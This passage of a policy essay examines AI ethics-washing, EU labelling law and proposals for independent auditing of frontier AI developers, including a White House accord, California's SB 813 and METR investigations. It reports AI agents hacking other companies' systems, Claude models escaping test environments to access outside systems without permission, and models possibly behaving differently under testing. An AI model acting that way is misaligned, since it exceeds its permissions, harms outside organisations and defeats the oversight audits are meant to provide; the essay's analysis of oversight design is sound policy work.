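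Investors also bring cases. Quinn Emanuel cites counts of seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) puts them at roughly 8% of all securities class actions in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 51 AI-related actions filed over five years accused companies of overstating or misrepresenting their AI.

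It is hard to tell how much all this deters ethics-washing. A $225,000 penalty is small beside the tens of millions that a start-up can raise with an exciting story, particularly if the chance of getting caught is low. Prison and industry bans are more serious because the company can't take these punishments for an executive. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 (SEC (2026)), so it can investigate only a small fraction of what companies say about AI.

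American law also gives companies wide latitude to make vague ethical claims. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court held that such a code expresses aspirations and does not promise investors that everyone will comply. The decision is understandable, since companies might otherwise stop publishing codes, but it makes vague statements legally safer than precise ones, which would tell readers more.

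### Europe's rule on labels, and the gap for AI

The EU has gone further with environmental and social labels. A 2024 directive on consumers and the green transition, whose rules member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, bans businesses from showing consumers a "sustainability label" unless a public authority created it or it rests on a certification scheme. The scheme must:

- be open on fair terms to every business that can meet its requirements
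- consult experts and other interested parties about those requirements
- have procedures for breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label
- have a competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the business, check compliance.

A company can therefore no longer design a green leaf label and award it to its own products. But a scheme could meet all four conditions and still pass 80% of careless firms, so the directive doesn't guarantee that a certificate is informative.

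The directive may cover some AI ethics labels, although no equivalent EU rule is aimed at them. Its definition includes labels that promote a product or business by its "social characteristics", and the preamble gives respect for human rights and equal treatment as examples. A "fair AI" badge on a consumer app could plausibly qualify, but a badge for technical safety or reliability fits the definition less well. The directive doesn't protect business buyers.

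Older EU consumer law fills part of the gap. It bans companies from displaying a quality mark without permission and from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. Breaking a code can also count as misleading if the company told consumers it was bound by the code and the commitment was firm and verifiable. An app maker that advertised its compliance with an AI code containing specific requirements could therefore be liable for ignoring them, whereas one that promised to "strive for fairness" probably would not be.

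The 2024 directive also covers promises, but only environmental ones. A company that advertises a future environmental improvement needs a public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. If a similar rule applied to AI safety, developers could still change their minds, but consumers could see whether a promise came with a plan.

For the most advanced models, the closest American equivalent is California's SB 53, which bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their safety frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also doesn't cover claims that are true but irrelevant, or promises that a company openly withdraws.

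### Do voluntary schemes delay regulation?

Critics often assert that voluntary codes hold back legislation. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) argues that the debate on AI relies too much on voluntary codes without monitoring or sanctions, and calls for binding law and stronger competition policy. That is a good argument against relying on codes alone, but it doesn't establish that the codes have held back legislation.

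The best evidence of a mechanism comes from environmental policy. In a series of experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in an industry had joined. A voluntary scheme can therefore reduce the demand for law even if nobody lies about it. However, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether legislatures passed fewer laws.

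Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group in Europe interrupted its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines came out the following April. The pause suited companies that wanted no new rules, but the stated reason was the deadline, and there is no evidence that companies arranged it.

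The guidelines also helped prepare the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and whose final text refers to the guidelines' seven principles. Several of the deleted red lines returned in binding form. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. It doesn't cover military AI, so the proposed limit on autonomous weapons did not return. The first bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the group published its guidelines. Without the guidelines, legislators might have reached the same result sooner or written a worse law.

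A voluntary scheme can also speed up a law while making it weaker. SB 53 looks like a case of a voluntary scheme preparing the way for a law if we consider only timing, but comparing it with the vetoed bill before it might suggest a successful effort to limit regulation.

One useful check for ethics-washing is how a company responds when a legislature proposes to make the company's own promise compulsory. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which is some evidence that it was not using its framework simply to avoid regulation. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company might object to the penalties or to having different rules in each state. But if a company opposed every binding version of its promise, including those with modest penalties, the accusation would be much more convincing.

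## What does this imply for the third-party AI safety standards now being built?

In September 2026, six leading AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. Illinois had already required yearly audits of large frontier developers, and California had just passed a law on who counts as a qualified assessor. Outsiders had verified few of the companies' safety frameworks before, so these plans are an advance. But the White House accord and the California law let a developer choose its assessor, pay for the assessment and release a model that did badly. In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made them report far more honestly.

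### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

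webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
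3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

An internal team can follow a model's training every day, which an outside auditor can't easily do. The outside auditor should find it easier to report bad news, but the findings go to the company's own board, and the accord has no rule for sharing them with the government, customers or the public.

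The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment or what independence requires. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to assess controls that the firm itself helped design. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of signatory Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

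A company could still face worse consequences for breaking a promise to the president than for breaking one it made on its own website, because the federal government is a large customer and can hurt a business in many other ways. But that pressure depends on the administration staying interested and the president wanting auditors to find problems.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines to the "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model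 safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of these deadlines is a weakness. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check, and it writes those standards itself. The auditor could then truthfully report that every control worked as intended, even if the company's standards were weak.

### California's law on independent assessors

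Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, the application process and the rules for suspending an assessor, so the first approved assessors may not start work until after that date.

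The law goes further than the accord does on independence. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether an assessor is free of the developer's control and manages its conflicts of interest. A developer may pay its assessor, but only at reasonable market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. Grounds for losing approval include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

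The ban on paying for results removes the crudest form of corruption, but an assessor that hopes to win next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The reform in Gujarat addressed this by assigning auditors at random.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an approved assessor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. Developers' main legal incentive to use one is modest. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

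CalMatters' *SB 813* shows that an earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general appoint private regulators for renewable three-year terms. The regulators would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the person harmed would have had to prove otherwise.

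Legal protection of this kind would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. It would also have made it harder for victims of a badly certified model to win compensation. By dropping the presumption, the legislature avoided these risks but removed the main disadvantage of not being certified. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* emphasises the industry's support for the final laws, which is easier to understand given how little they require of developers.

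A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the law sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified on the California bills, reports that an unregistered person or company may not offer or carry out an AI audit. California therefore requires auditors to register but does not require developers to use them.

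### Other plans in America and Britain

Illinois has taken the opposite approach, requiring the audits before any state has a finished system for approving the auditors. Its law also covers auditors' access and how the results are kept and published, as the Transparency Coalition explains. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. If the three states define a qualified assessor differently, a developer may have to satisfy all of them, or may lobby for a single weaker national rule.

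Proposals for a national rule already exist, including the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework in June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes part of that plan as "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. As with SB 53, a company is giving legislators a ready-made text when they need one. For third-party assessment, the important question is whether a federal bill would keep Illinois's audit requirement or replace it with something voluntary.

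Companies have also discussed an industry standards body since July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay about one. The accord gives them another starting point, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. An industry body would have the most knowledgeable members and could revise its tests quickly. To gain authority, it would also need to get evidence from members that don't want to share it and impose penalties that hurt them. Expelling Google from a six-member body would embarrass Google, but it might damage the body more.

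The British government has been more cautious. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concluded that it was too early to accredit firms that assess AI, because the standards they would work to were still immature. The government chose to begin with a code of ethics for individual assessors and a description of the skills they need, and announced an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. This avoids officially endorsing tests that may not work, but British buyers will have to judge assessors largely for themselves for some time.

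### Who controls an assessment

The word "independent" appears in nearly all of these plans, so five practical questions are more useful for comparing them. The table applies these questions to the accord and SB 813 and, for contrast, to the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act. Those powers let the Commission investigate whether a developer is complying with the Act or whether its model poses a serious risk to the public, but they don't require every model to pass a test before release.

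| Question | White House accord | California's SB 813 | Commission evaluations under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The Commission, which can test the model itself or appoint experts |
| Who pays? | The developer hires the auditor | The developer may pay, whatever the result | The Commission |
| What may the assessor see? | Not specified | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The model and, on request, its source code |
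| Who may publish the findings? | Not specified | The assessor must report yearly on its methods, but not on each model | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Who can refuse a model that fails? | Only the developer | Only the developer | The Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it |

The Illinois law does better than the accord on access and publication because it at least has rules on both. The British roadmap mostly leaves all five questions to the contract between the assessor and its client.

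Two investigations by METR in 2026 show how these questions come up in practice. METR, a non-profit funded mainly by donations, is among the most independent assessors in the field.

The first investigation, by METR, followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided for free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

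If OpenAI had refused, donors would have had to find $400,000 for computing alone, and OpenAI could refuse next time. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong or that OpenAI influenced them. Using a related model is a separate problem, because it could overlook the behaviour investigators most need to find if it shares a blind spot with the model under investigation.

Anthropic gave METR good access but limited what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used internal company data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

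Anthropic had a serious reason to remove passages. If a report on the dangers of rapid progress explains how to make progress faster, publishing it in full could increase the danger. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping that information from competitors, and an outside reader can't tell which reason led to each removal.

The assessment was still useful. METR published a conclusion readers could not have reached from public information, and it separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Saying nothing would have been awkward for the company, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the statement.

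SB 813 contains a sensible rule for redactions, but it covers only the assessors' yearly reports on their methods. An assessor may remove trade secrets or information that would threaten security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A stronger rule would extend these requirements to findings about models and let a public official read the complete text, so that the official could judge whether the developer had a legitimate reason for a redaction or was only hiding something embarrassing.

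### Where the comparison with forests and trade breaks down

The older schemes are a good guide to auditors' incentives, but they are less useful for understanding some features of frontier AI that affect how a scheme should work.

Forest certifiers and factory auditors have thousands of potential clients. An assessor of frontier models may have only six or ten, so losing one could cost it a large part of its income. Small numbers also make it hard to find out whether a scheme works. Suppose researchers randomly put three of six developers under a new audit system and kept the rest under the old one. Even the strongest possible result, in which all three developers under the new system turned out safer than all three under the old one, would occur by chance one time in 20.

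Having so few developers does have an advantage, though. Keeping a permanent team inside each of six companies is feasible, whereas no government could station an inspector in every coffee cooperative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals that include placing outside assessors within AI companies. A permanent team would see problems that yearly visitors miss, but its members might also come to share the company's point of view.

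Private buyers have little power over the leading AI developers, but governments have somewhat more. According to StateScoop, California now requires AI vendors that want state contracts to address risks such as bias and civil rights violations. If a group of governments bought only from developers that had undergone a demanding assessment, developers would find the group harder to ignore than any single company. But governments also want the best models, so a developer could refuse the assessment and expect them to buy anyway.

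Tests for AI are also much less mature than the measurements behind the older schemes. An engineer who samples a factory's wastewater knows what the reading means, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Assessors also have trouble predicting how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

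Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous ability. A test detects it in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, 8 dangerous ones and 72 safe ones would pass. A pass would therefore lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 10%, which is helpful but not very reassuring.

A second test could reduce the chance to about 5%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If both tests miss the same ability because neither assessor knows how to draw it out of the model, passing twice means no more than passing once. This is a reason to use several assessors with different methods. A single standard test would make results easier to compare, but every assessor who used it would miss the same things.

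Unlike a forest, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testing can also cause harm. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from testing environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents too. An assessor therefore needs secure facilities as well as good judgement, which makes assessment expensive and limits the number of qualified firms.

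AI systems change so quickly that it is hard to say what a certificate covers. A developer can alter a model's instructions, tools or safeguards after an assessment, and each change may matter more than the difference between two versions of the model. Quarterly retesting, as in AIUC-1, limits how long a certificate can be out of date, but the system can still change between tests. A better approach would be to require developers to notify their assessor before giving a model a new tool or a wider audience, so that the assessor could decide whether the old results still applied. This would depend on developers reporting their changes honestly.

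Finally, many of the people at risk from an AI model never bought it. A bank harmed by a faulty AI agent it bought can demand a better product. But if a model helps somebody build a weapon or hacks into a stranger's computer, the victims have no purchase to withhold. Forest campaigners faced a similar problem and partly solved it through shoppers and retailers. The same approach could work for AI, but the harm would have to be visible enough to campaign about, and many of the most serious risks have not yet produced any victims.

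This last difference is the strongest argument for involving the state. A voluntary certificate can serve buyers well and still do little for outsiders, because neither the seller nor the buyer has to pay for harm to outsiders. Courts can make a developer pay afterwards, but that is of little use if the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the company's assets.

### Standards written by the industry

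Mueller and Yoo would rely mainly on voluntary consensus standards. The case for this is strongest while the tests are still changing. The people who build and attack AI models know the most about how they fail, and a committee can correct a bad test sooner than a legislature can amend a law. Companies also follow a standard more willingly when their own engineers helped write it.

Critics can reply that skipping a safety test saves a company time, whereas ignoring a common internet protocol only hurts it. Consensus can also give the least willing member a veto, so the standard may only describe what every company already does. Such a standard would still be a useful starting point for auditors, who now have little except a developer's own policy to check the developer against.

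An industry body also faces antitrust risk. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Eleven days later, representatives of all four companies signed an accord that commits the companies to meet regularly about safety standards.

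Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

If rivals agree on how to measure whether a model can design a pathogen, they can still compete on price, quality and speed. But if they agree not to release a better model before June, customers lose the earlier access that competition would have given them. There may be good safety reasons for such a delay, but agreeing to it looks much more like what antitrust law forbids than agreeing on a test does, and a government order would be a legally safer way to achieve it.

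Antitrust law can also protect a safety standard from the companies that write it. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wiring, feared that a fire safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a steel company could be liable for the result. An AI safety standard could also shut out competitors if, for example, large developers wrote a requirement that only they could afford. A blanket antitrust exemption would make such a requirement harder to challenge.

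An open standards body with published procedures would therefore be safer than private meetings between the six signatories. A 2004 law limits the damages such bodies face in American antitrust cases if they notify the authorities, but it doesn't limit damages for the companies taking part. SB 813 offers another forum by requiring the state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so officials would be present when rivals discuss standards.

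### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different division of work in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every AI company must choose one of these regulators and buy oversight from it. The government checks the regulators and can take away their licences.

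The plan is meant to combine compulsory oversight with the speed and expertise of private firms. Competing regulators would have an incentive to invent cheaper and better tests, and they could pay salaries that a public agency can't. Unlike a voluntary certificate, the plan would require every developer to have a regulator. The first version of SB 813 was similar, but it offered developers legal protection for taking part instead of requiring them to.

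Critics worry that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government would revoke a regulator's licence if the regulator missed its targets. This could work well for harms that happen often. If the self-driving cars overseen by one regulator had twice as many accidents as those overseen by another, officials would soon notice.

Judging private regulators by their results works badly for rare disasters. If a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a lax one allows 1 in 100, the lax one still has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. Both would probably have a perfect record, and the lax one would have more customers because its oversight cost less. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires much of the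 expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

Six developers may also be too few customers to support real competition among licensed regulators. They look more promising for businesses that use AI in areas such as hiring, lending or medicine, where there are thousands of potential customers and failures happen often enough to be counted.

### A clearinghouse for accreditation and funding

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, favours a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors and handle their funding. Developers could pay into a common fund, which the clearinghouse would use to pay a qualified assessor it chose for each job. Assessors would then no longer need to please the companies they examined to get more work.

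This design has the best experimental support, since the successful reform in Gujarat included both independent selection and independent payment. The cost also looks manageable. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the fund's $30 million would cover the computing credits for 75 investigations at the price of METR's Hugging Face investigation, though salaries and secure facilities would take a large share of the money.

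But a clearinghouse would not solve every problem. Inspectors in Gujarat had legal authority to see a chimney, whereas an AI developer can refuse to show an assessor its most sensitive data unless a statute or contract requires access. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked an assessment could stop paying. Random assignment also helps less when only two or three assessors understand the subject, because a developer will soon deal with the same people again.

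Accreditation can screen out incompetent firms, but it can also favour large audit companies with the staff to complete the paperwork. Academics and independent security researchers sometimes find faults that no developer asked them to look for, so a clearinghouse should let them report those faults without an invitation or a certificate.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is less concerned with which institution is chosen than with the conditions any institution must meet. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a rule that appears too narrow to change much.

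That warning also applies to the accord. The threats it names are mostly catastrophic, such as chemical and biological weapons. An auditor could approve a company's controls on all of them without asking whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or its hiring software rejects disabled applicants. Adding every possible harm to one audit would make it slow and superficial, so separate assessments for different risks make more sense. Each report should state which harms it leaves out.

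### Testing by governments

A government could also test the models itself. Public testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they have a duty to people who never bought the product. Some of them can also use classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should have.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In early June 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

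This history illustrates the main objection to public testing: it can disappear after an election. Governments also have mixed motives. An administration that wants its country to lead in AI, and buys the technology for its military, may not want its testers to announce that the leading national product is unsafe. Public agencies also struggle to match developers' salaries. The European Commission has tried to get around this by drawing on outside specialists, and Stan notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

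Public testing has one advantage over any private scheme, because a government can be given the legal power to stop a release. Private assessors can warn a developer, publish their concerns or withhold a certificate, but a developer with eager customers may still release the model. Whether a government should have that power is as much a political question as a technical one. Today's tests are so unreliable that a regulator using them would block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones.

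These designs can be combined, and a combination looks better than any of them alone. Private specialists could write and revise the tests, a clearinghouse could select and pay the assessors, and a public authority could guarantee access, read the redacted evidence and decide what happens to a model that fails. The Gujarat experiment supports using a clearinghouse, and the weak results of New York's hiring law suggest why the public authority is necessary. Nobody has tried the full combination on AI, and it would need legislation because a developer has little reason to give up control of its own audit.

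The six companies could improve the accord without waiting for a law. Each is supposed to have hired an auditor by 31 December, and each could publish the main terms of the contract: the auditor's other business with the company, the systems the auditor may examine, the date of the report, and who decides what to redact. A company that published these terms would put pressure on the other five to do the same. If all six kept them secret, the public would know that the companies had auditors but not whether those auditors could find problems.
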